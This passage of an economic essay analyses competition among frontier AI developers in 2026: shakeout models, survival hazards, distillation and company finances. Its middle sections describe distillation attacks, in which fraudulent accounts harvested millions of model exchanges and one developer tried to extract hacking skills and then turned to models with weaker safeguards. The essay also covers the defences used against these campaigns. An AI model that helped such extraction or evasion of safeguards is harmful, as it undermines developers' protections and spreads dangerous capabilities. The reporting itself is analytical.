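where p is the price of a car and c the cost of making one with technology that everyone has. The firm spends r on research, which lowers its cost per car by a·g(r), and a is higher for firms that are better at research. It makes q cars, and m(Δq) is the cost of expanding output by Δq.

Research that lowers the cost of making a car costs the same however many cars a firm makes, but the saving applies to every car. A saving of one dollar per car is worth $100,000 to a firm that makes 100,000 cars and only $1,000 to a firm that makes 1,000. Large firms therefore do more research. As costs and prices fall, firms that are small or bad at research start losing money and leave. Eventually even a skilled newcomer can't enter, because it would have to start small.

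In the model, every firm can copy every innovation for free one period later, yet the shakeout still happens. Fast copying keeps firms' technology equal, but it doesn't fund the next round of research. This weakens the case that AI developers will survive because they copy one another quickly.

The record of American carmakers fits one of the model's main predictions, that early entrants have a lasting advantage. A rival theory is that a single invention can drive many firms out. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, studied American tyre makers, many of which disappeared in the 1920s. Car sales don't seem to explain the exits. The data instead suggest that the cause was the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916 that favoured larger-scale production and forced out firms that failed to adopt it. If this theory is right, an industry can look healthy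 until a breakthrough arrives that some firms can't use. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared three theories of this kind using cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin, but all four industries had sharp shakeouts, so they can't show how often shakeouts happen.

Beraja and Buera (2025), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, found that the number of firms had peaked only in recent years in almost all of the 155 digital and AI industries they studied in the United States. If these industries follow the usual course, most of the shakeout is still to come. In the median industry, large firms were 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times among carmakers at their peak. In the paper's model, bigger differences in scale lead to a more abrupt shakeout.

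The data cover start-ups funded by venture capital, in categories such as "Deep Learning/Machine Learning", and most of those firms have never tried to build a frontier model. The results are therefore not a forecast for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Beraja and Buera also restrict the model to cases where large firms never leave the market, so it can't estimate how likely one of the last three is to drop out.

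### The rule of three and four

Bruce Henderson, who founded the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), proposed in 1976 that a stable competitive market never has more than three significant competitors, and that the largest has at most four times the share of the smallest. His argument relies on the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall as a firm produces more. When two firms are nearly equal, either can gain a lot by taking sales from the other, so they fight until one is about twice as big. The weakest firm in the market is usually the one that suffers. Shares end up in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

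BCG (2012) tested this on more than 10,000 companies. Between 1976 and 2009, an average of 78% of industries had one, two or three firms with a market share above 10%. Industries with two or three such firms were the most stable, and others tended to move towards having two or three. Where there were three, the market-share ratio between leading firms was close to two in nearly 60% of cases. High-bandwidth memory, the kind used in AI chips, is a recent example that fits this pattern. Three firms make essentially all of it, and its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4,174 according to Akimitsu, close to the 4,286 that shares of exactly 4:2:1 would give.

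But the rule fit fast-changing industries poorly. BCG says it doesn't seem to apply to software, IT services or consumer electronics. In calm industries led by three firms, the return on assets was 6.1 percentage points higher than in calm industries with more leaders. In turbulent industries, which surely include AI, there was no such advantage, perhaps because new technology changes what matters before the largest firm can profit from its lower costs.

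Even where Henderson's rule holds, it sets only a maximum, and the three-developer test requires at least three. An industry with one dominant firm satisfies "no more than three" as well as an industry with three, and BCG's 78% includes both. The rule is a reason to doubt that six or seven frontier developers will last, but it can't show that three will.

### Turning the cases into an annual hazard

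For each of the seven fields in the table, we find the first listed year-end with exactly three leaders and check whether there were still three leaders four years later.

Chips (from 2018), memory (2013), hard drives (2012), passenger jets (1984) and cloud computing (2021) all pass. Search passes narrowly. The clock starts at the end of 2005, and at the end of 2009 Yahoo was still running its own engine, though it had already agreed to give it up. Phones fail, because the three leaders of 2011 were two by 2012. That makes six out of seven, or 86%. If the annual hazard h is constant, then

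(1 − h)⁴ = 6/7, so h = 1 − (6/7)^(1/4) ≈ 3.8%

A few defensible changes to the cases move this figure a long way:

| Cases | Still three after four years | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 6 of 7 | 3.8% |
| The same, with the search clock starting one year later | 5 of 7 | 8.1% |
| The same, also failing chips because Intel fell so far behind | 4 of 7 | 13.1% |
| Cloud, search and phones only | 2 of 3 | 9.6% |
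| All seven plus American cars from 1930, nuclear weapons and space launch | 9 of 10 | 2.6% |

Seven cases would leave wide uncertainty even if nobody disputed how to classify them. The 95% interval around six out of seven runs from 42% to over 99%, which corresponds to hazards of about 0.1% to 19% a year.

Looking at only four years also ignores what happened later, so passenger jets count as a pass even though they lost their third maker after 13 years. Another method is to divide the number of breakdowns by the total number of years in which the fields had three leaders. The seven fields had three breakdowns in 59 such years, so the hazard is about 5% a year. The rate was much lower in chips, memory, drives and jets, which had one breakdown in 48 years (2% a year), than in cloud, search and phones, which had two in 11 years (18% a year).

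AI shares features with both groups. A frontier model needs enormous investment, like a chip factory, but once trained it can reach customers worldwide within days, like a search engine. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that this combination pushes the most capable models towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. An annual hazard of about 8% seems a reasonable starting point for the three-developer test. It is higher than the simple count gives because the test requires closeness as well as survival. Over four years it implies a 72% chance of passing, though the same cases could easily support anything from 57% to 85%.

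The two-developer test looks much more likely to be met. Counting from the same dates, the seven fields have kept at least two leaders for more than 100 years combined, with one breakdown at most and none if Microsoft still counts as Google's rival in search. That is a hazard of 1% a year or less, though this estimate also includes firms that had fallen well behind.

### How far the comparison holds

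The list is a biased sample because it contains well-known fields. People remember three-way rivalries that lasted. If a field goes from three rivals to one within a year or two, people remember it as a monopoly and may never think to include it. For example, there were several personal-computer operating systems in the early 1980s, but about a decade later Windows had around 90% of the market, as Beraja and Buera note.

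Another omission, lithography (the machines that print circuits onto chips), is closer to AI because every frontier developer depends on it. ASML, Nikon and Canon all made advanced lithography machines at the start of the 2000s. Canon stopped making the most advanced ones later that decade, and Nikon never brought a machine to market for the next technology, extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is now the only supplier of the most advanced machines, which gives an HHI of 10,000. Including lithography raises the pooled hazard for three rivals from 5% to about 6%, and including PC operating systems as well raises the hazard for two rivals to about 2%. Markets fall to a single supplier less often than to two or three, but it does happen.

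In broader samples, whether concentration has risen depends on how one defines a market. Akimitsu cites Grullon and colleagues, who found that more than three-quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Akimitsu also cites Benkard and colleagues, who used narrow product markets and found that median concentration, measured by HHI, fell between 1994 and 2019. A steady drift towards monopoly is therefore a poor default assumption.

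A more serious problem is that a shakeout may happen faster in AI than it did in these other fields. Most of these shakeouts took far longer than four years. Chipmakers took 16 years to go from about 25 to three, and American carmakers took 32 years to go from 272 to nine. But shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves quickly, and AI developers replace their best models every few months, while a new generation of chips takes two or three years. If companies risk falling behind with each new generation, four years of AI could be equivalent to several decades of chipmaking. The quickest collapse in the table was also in a young market, smartphones, where products changed every year.

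None of these products did much of the work of designing its own successor, either. Chips come closest, since engineers design each generation on computers that contain the previous one. But Intel, Samsung and TSMC could all buy those computers, so every competitor benefited. An AI developer can keep its best model for its own researchers, and no case in the table shows what happens to rivalry when the leader can do that.

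## Why followers have kept up with the leader

Chinese developers' models have not fallen steadily further behind those of the American leaders, even though the Chinese developers have far less computing power. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at a steady six months or so, and admitted that many experts, himself included, had expected it to grow. A few months later, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) still listed the steady gap as a surprise.

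Lambert wonders whether the answer lies in how performance depends on compute. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, each doubling adds the same number of points. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's compute, and both sides' effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) grows g-fold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

log k / log g years

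Suppose compute grows tenfold a year. A follower with a third of the leader's compute is then just under six months behind, and one with a tenth is a year behind. The lag grows only if the leader's relative advantage grows, so a steady lag needs no special explanation, but a lag shorter than the difference in compute implies does. To be six months behind instead of twelve, the follower with a tenth of the compute would need help equivalent to about three times as much compute, which knowledge leaking from the leaders could provide.

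### Papers, people and proof that something works

Every frontier developer builds on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Competitors have learned about later advances in less obvious ways. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the clues that preceded o1-preview, the model with which OpenAI introduced long step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding each step of a solution and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for poker-playing AI. By mid-2024, every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer before answering.

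OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but the release showed that the approach worked, which is useful for a rival to know when deciding where to spend scarce compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of its models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the approach independently.

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 17 months, a later version of R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5, and Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8. The time roughly halved from each era to the next. But the leading labs were also releasing models faster, every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Catching up therefore took about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 of the leaders' release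 cycles, which means followers have sped up, but no more than the leaders have.

Staff who leave a developer take with them knowledge that never appears in papers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral. California courts won't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Lambert adds that Silicon Valley tolerates a lot of informal talk about technical secrets between friends at different companies, while Chinese developers share ideas more deliberately and build on one another's work.

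It's hard to measure any of this in months. Meta is one suggestive case. Its Llama 4 Maverick disappointed in April 2025, and that summer it recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. By late November 2026 it had a model ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Meta also had plenty of money and chips, so hiring doesn't explain all of its progress. Departures can set a follower back. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* describes Alibaba's Qwen family of small models as "shrouded in uncertainty" after key people left.

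The falling cost of a given level of capability also helps followers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with about a sixth as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model, came close to GPT-4o. Qwen 3.5 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, is arguably better than the original ChatGPT. When better methods spread to everyone, g rises and the lag in months shrinks. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, raising g from 10 to 20 cuts the lag from twelve months to about nine. But the leader benefits from the same methods, so the follower remains the same number of points behind.

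Open-weight releases limit how far any developer can fall behind. A developer that trails can study the best open model, borrow its design or train on its output, and nobody can revoke its access. Lambert notes that American and Chinese researchers both used to experiment on Meta's Llama, and that Qwen has since become the default. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that American companies increasingly adapt Chinese open-weight models or train smaller ones on their answers.

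### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The developer first collects questions and tasks that cover the skills it wants. The teacher responds to them, ideally writing out its reasoning as well as its answer, and the developer discards the responses that are wrong or badly written. The student then works through the rest one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce

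−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token and p is the probability that the student gave to that token. The total is low when the student would probably have written the same thing.

This is also why a student learns more from the teacher's reasoning than from its answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, but the working behind it can run to thousands of tokens, and the student trains on all of them. Later, the teacher can score the student's own attempts, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of responses that scored well.

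Even a small amount of data can be useful. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model.

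Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller can therefore start learning from a new frontier model almost as soon as it is released.

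The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Outside researchers have tested the accusation by checking whether open-weight models continue a line of reasoning as closed ones do. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that, for certain prompts, Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers warn that resemblance can't prove distillation. The lack of resemblance doesn't clear DeepSeek either, since a developer could rewrite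 the data before training on it.

### What the 2026 defences have done

Anthropic's defences focus on reasoning. Claude now gives users a summary of its thinking and keeps the original encrypted. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that stops customers from changing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed. Anthropic introduced this check for new accounts and has since extended it to all accounts using the newest models. Other systems look for networks of linked accounts, block suspicious requests and require proof of identity.

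Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its safety system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. According to Anthropic, the defenses also meant turning away significant revenue, the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports.

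Cutting the data by 90% probably reduces what a student model learns by much less than 90%. A cut that size would leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three developers in the February report had collected together. Anthropic's research found that distillation could improve a model substantially with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested. The company also can't count distillation it fails to detect, and developers can still buy logs of other people's conversations with Claude.

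Distillers have also switched from one developer's models to another's. After Anthropic tightened its controls, DeepSeek and Moonshot made extensive use of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published server logs or training data to support this. OpenAI had its own defences by then, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes stopping an operation that began in July, which the company linked partly to people at Moonshot.

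Google became the next target. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports a rush to distill the latest Gemini models. A source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a late-November Reuters report in The Business Times, says Moonshot has begun distilling Meta's models too. One company's defences therefore achieve little while another's strong model remains easy to query. Meta may not hurry to stop distillation, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly defended it as an important principle of open-source development.

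Even so, the defences seem to have slowed Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, and one of Reuters' sources partly blames the defences. Another says they have slowed Moonshot. New American restrictions on rented computing power took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain much of a delay to a model due that month. They could explain later delays, so it will be difficult to isolate the effect of the defences in 2027.

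Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from three to six months to about nine if distillation becomes even harder. That estimate also depends on chip restrictions, so distillation can't explain the whole increase. Safeguards against distillation alone seem more likely to add one to three months. That would raise the average Chinese lag from seven months to between eight and ten, which would still pass the two-country test, but by only two to four months.

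### What explains the short gap

A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Moonshot has the best Chinese model, although its recorded total of exchanges with Claude between May and July was less than a sixth of Alibaba's. This suggests that the number of exchanges isn't decisive, but the comparison is crude, because quality matters too and Anthropic sees only its own traffic. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance isn't among the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, and it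 still develops models. A large Chinese company can apparently do without distillation, though ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot or Z.ai.

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, is some evidence that efficiency helps followers keep up. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the design would provide roughly the factor of three in the earlier example, although training compute doesn't fall in exact proportion to parameter count. The leaders are looking for similar savings, and they can copy any design that Z.ai publishes.

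Benchmarks that overstate followers' abilities would make the gap look shorter than it is. The wider gap on private tests supports this explanation, as does the experience of people who use the models. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Interconnects also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. Still, an overstatement of constant size can't explain why the gap didn't grow. To hide a growing gap, followers would have had to get better at gaming the tests each year, at just the right rate.

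The explanation is therefore mixed. A fairly stable ratio of compute would keep the gap steady, while copying and efficient engineering make it shorter than that ratio alone would allow. Measuring the gap on public benchmarks takes off a few more months. Interconnects expects that changes affecting distillation won't determine the balance between open and closed models. That view will look right if the best Chinese model of mid-2027 is still within seven or eight months of the leader while the safeguards hold.

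### Catching up with last season's frontier

A follower can match a famous model and still not be close to the leader. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, three months after o1-preview had started the next era. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, three days before OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5.5 Pro.

Distillation is a poor way to get ahead, because the student model learns what its teacher can already do while the teacher's developer trains a successor. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Interconnects gives open models only a small chance of taking the lead, because they would need either a scientific breakthrough that the leading labs didn't learn about or a halt in progress at the frontier.

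Companies that took the lead had usually gone in a different direction from their competitors. While OpenAI and Google competed on reasoning tests, Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, programs that carry out long software tasks by themselves. Coding agents became the main product of the next era, and the other companies had to catch up with Anthropic.

Followers only need to stay close to the leader for all three tests to be passed, but the tests depend on different ways of keeping up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can afford their own research and pick up ideas from one another through papers, staff and public releases. Blocking distillation should therefore barely affect the three-developer test unless one of them falls behind and Moonshot has to take its place. It is much more likely to affect the two-country test.

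Distillation may also become less useful as training changes. Modern agents learn mostly by practising in simulated workplaces with tools and automatic scoring. According to Interconnects, the most valuable ingredients are now these environments and their tasks, which a developer never has to show customers. But a rival can still use a developer's model to help build its own environments. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and that Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge answers.

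### Why buyers and suppliers keep rivals going

Few large customers need the best model for everything. Interconnects describes businesses under pressure to move repetitive work to small open models, which can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, while keeping the leaders' models for harder tasks. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI handled through its developer interface at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Governments and companies also worry about depending on one supplier, which gives them a reason to support a second even when it's slightly worse.

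Companies switch models less often than this may suggest. Lambert says many companies set up an open model once, find it good enough and never replace it. Adoption is also heavily concentrated in the most successful models. Demand for variety can therefore support several developers, but it may not support every new one.

Cloud companies help followers keep up by selling their competitors' models. Customers can buy Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, although Google makes Gemini, Amazon has its own models, and Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside investor. A cloud company earns money from computing whichever model the customer chooses, and it might lose the customer if it offered only its own. Smaller developers can therefore reach thousands of businesses without a large sales force. Nvidia has a similar interest, since it has more buyers for its chips when more companies build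 on open models.

All of this brings in revenue that lets a developer in third or fourth place keep training, though it doesn't transfer technical knowledge. The leaders also learn from their customers' use where agents fail. Interconnects considers this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could pull away from open ones.

### What more secrecy would change

| If leaders | What weakens | What mostly survives |
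|---|---|---|
| Hide reasoning | Distillation from reasoning transcripts | Distillation from final answers, staff movement, seeing what works |
| Publish less | Shared research and shared savings in cost | Distillation, staff movement, open-weight releases |
| Withhold models | All distillation from those models, and seeing what works if nobody announces it | Staff movement, published research |

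Withholding models would do the most damage to followers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5, which is public, but gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

Publishing less would hurt newcomers more than established rivals, who can hire people with the missing knowledge. Open-weight releases now come mainly from Chinese developers, who may also become more secretive. Alibaba has already kept the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private.

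A leader that withholds its best model loses sales and the chance to learn from how people use it, and its customers may switch to a rival that's only slightly behind. Close competition therefore discourages secrecy. But a company six months ahead could keep its newest model in-house and still sell the best one on the market, so it would lose much less by withholding the new model.

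## Cost, capital and the number of developers that can survive

A developer can match every technical advance and still drop out because it can't pay to train its next model. Very few companies earn enough, from AI or anything else, to train frontier models year after year.

### Why one supplier could be cheapest

The case for a natural monopoly, as Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, set it out, begins with a cost that doesn't depend on the number of customers. A developer pays for computing, data and researchers before it sells anything. After that, each extra answer costs little. If training costs F and each unit of use costs c, the average cost of q units is

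F/q + c

and it falls as q grows. Suppose training costs $20 billion a year and answering the whole world's requests costs another $40 billion. One developer could do everything for $60 billion. Three would spend $100 billion between them, because each has to train its own model.

A developer can also adapt one model for lawyers, doctors and programmers more cheaply than three companies can each build their own. A popular model brings in usage data that shows its developer where it fails. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce, so even a well-funded newcomer may not be able to get them. Vipra and Korinek expected plenty of competition among cheaper models behind the frontier. Their 2025 paper again finds a structural tendency towards concentration, which, in Akimitsu's summary, results from economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent.

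So far, the number of developers at the frontier has risen even though training has become far more expensive. OpenAI was alone there at the end of 2023, and two years later three developers were within six months of the best model. One reason may be that a trained model loses its value quickly. A railway company can use its track for decades, but an AI developer has to pay F again every few months to stay in front, and each time its rivals get another chance to catch up.

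Extra use isn't very cheap, either. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That figure combines training with serving customers, so it doesn't show what one more customer costs. But agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question, so the second step of the argument is weaker than it was in 2023.

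### Why a bigger market may not have room for more firms

If fixed costs stayed the same, growth would make room for more developers, though slowly. In a standard economic model of N equal firms that share total sales of S, each earns S/N² before fixed costs. They can all cover a fixed cost of F as long as

N ≤ √(S/F)

so a market four times as large supports twice as many firms.

The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this breaks down when firms can spend money to make their product better. In a larger market, a better product is worth more, so every firm spends more on quality and the fixed cost grows with the market. Economists call such costs endogenous. If making a product u times as good costs u^β times as much, a simple version of Sutton's model gives

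N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

and the size of the market has dropped out altogether. If doubling quality doubles the cost (β = 1), there is room for two firms. If it costs about six times as much there is room for three, and at 23 times there is room for four. Steep costs protect rivals because a leader that tries to run away gets too little for its money.

This is mildly encouraging for AI, where each further gain in benchmark scores requires multiplying the compute. In the model, though, quality means what buyers will pay for, and nobody has measured β on that scale. Customers might pay ten times as much for an agent that finishes a job as for one that nearly does.

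A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year. Suppose half of that is left after the cost of serving customers. Dividing this half by an annual budget for training and research gives the number of developers it could support:

| Annual revenue to share | $10 billion budget each | $25 billion each | $75 billion each |
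|---|---|---|---|
| $108 billion | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| $324 billion | 16 | 6 | 2 |

If revenue and budgets both triple, the number of developers that can survive stays at two. The middle column is probably closest to current spending, since OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

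Unequal shares are harder on the third-largest developer. Henderson's ratio of 4:2:1 would split the same $54 billion a year into about $31 billion, $15 billion and $8 billion. The third developer would need other funding, which Google currently gets from advertising and OpenAI from investors.

### The accounts in late 2026

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after the largest IPO in history. The offering raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and existing shareholders received the rest. Nvidia, Google, AMD and others bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

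| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet (all of Google's parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Result | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion, before share-based pay | Net profit of $26.2 billion |
| Cash and securities at the end of September | $131.9 billion | Not public | $265.1 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from the amended prospectus it filed with the American securities regulator, which shows a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) explains that $94.3 billion of this is an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into shares rose in value with the company. The operating loss followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The prospectus attributes the loss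 mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.

Anthropic's future bills are a bigger worry. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, but only $69.8 billion of it in the first year. The other $378 billion averages roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If computing still took 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $210 billion a year in revenue, three times its third-quarter rate. It would get there in less than a year at its recent growth of nearly 50% a quarter, or in almost three years at 50% a year. Some of the contracts are conditional, so the final bill could be lower.

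OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, although revenue rose by about half, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Anthropic's operating loss includes such pay. Without it, Anthropic made a profit of about 15% of revenue, or around $2.5 billion, which is the fair figure to compare with OpenAI's loss.

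How long OpenAI can keep operating depends on whether its revenue keeps growing faster than its costs. In the third quarter, revenue grew by about 50% and costs by about 25%. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even (before share-based pay) in the third quarter of 2027, after losing about another $27 billion. If revenue growth slowed to 25% and costs kept growing at 25%, it would be losing more than $26 billion a quarter by then. The early signs are mixed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

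Google can pay for its models out of profits from search advertising and cloud computing, but not for all the data centres it is building. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash in the third quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026). To meet its plan for the year, it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Spending at that rate could leave a gap of more than $20 billion a quarter, which its reserves would cover for about three years. Alphabet can also borrow or sell shares, as it did in the third quarter. Much of the equipment serves cloud customers, so Alphabet could cut back substantially before it had to reduce spending on Gemini.

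### A two-horse race, but which two?

In *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) concludes that only Anthropic and Google are still in contention. Pejic argues that money often turns directly into better models in frontier AI. Anthropic can now raise money from the public, and Google has its own chips, cloud, models and billions of users. OpenAI wants to go public in 2027, but investors can compare it with Anthropic and would demand a heavy discount. Pejic calls this a down-round trap. Selling shares at a lower valuation would raise too little cash and damage the company's story, while staying private leaves it dependent on a smaller group of investors.

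The arithmetic gives this some support. Anthropic sold about 5.4% of the company in its IPO. If OpenAI sold the same share at a valuation of $625 billion, half what it was last seeking, it would raise $34 billion, enough to cover nine months of losses at the current rate.

Such predictions have a poor record, though. Weber and Renbarger (2025) recall in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that in 2024 the contest looked like Google against OpenAI and Microsoft, with Anthropic among the smaller players. Parekh's two contenders in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, and Pejic's are Anthropic and Google. Commentators have named every possible pair of these three companies, and each time the company they left out was still competing or soon came back.

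Spending also predicts model quality less reliably than Pejic suggests. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet Anthropic finished that year within six months of the best model. In late November 2026 the two were level on the ECI despite their very different finances. OpenAI can pass the next few year-end checks without becoming profitable, as long as it finds investors to cover its losses, and it has had no trouble doing so thus far.

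Pejic would look right if OpenAI postponed its flotation beyond 2027 and cut its spending on compute. Even then, the three-developer test would fail only if no other company took OpenAI's place. Meta already has a model ahead of the best Chinese one, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its flotation in June (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

### If the money stops

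All of this assumes that investors keep paying. Interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali describes "a basic math problem": J.P. Morgan expects $5 trillion of AI investment by 2030, but revenue at the time was in the tens of billions. Revenue has since grown a great deal, but so have investment commitments.

Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes how a crash could start. The leading models are so similar that developers compete on price, and in the summer of 2026 some offered discounts of up to 75%. Pricing below cost makes sense only for a company that expects to outlast the others and charge more later, and debts fall due in the meantime. Customers may also settle for less capable models. In a September survey of 200 companies, cheaper open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens that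 businesses used, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026).

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railways, unless regulators act first. Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) recounts how Britain's larger railway companies bought failed ones for very little after 1847. In AI, the likely buyers are the cloud companies, which have profits from other businesses and own the data centres that a bankrupt developer would have been renting. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* imagines even Anthropic growing slightly too slowly to pay for its computing contracts and having to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

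A crash would hurt the buyers too. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, points out that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A crash would reverse these paper gains, and the cloud companies would lose some of their largest customers at the same time. Sharma fears that one failure could spread through the whole network of shareholdings.

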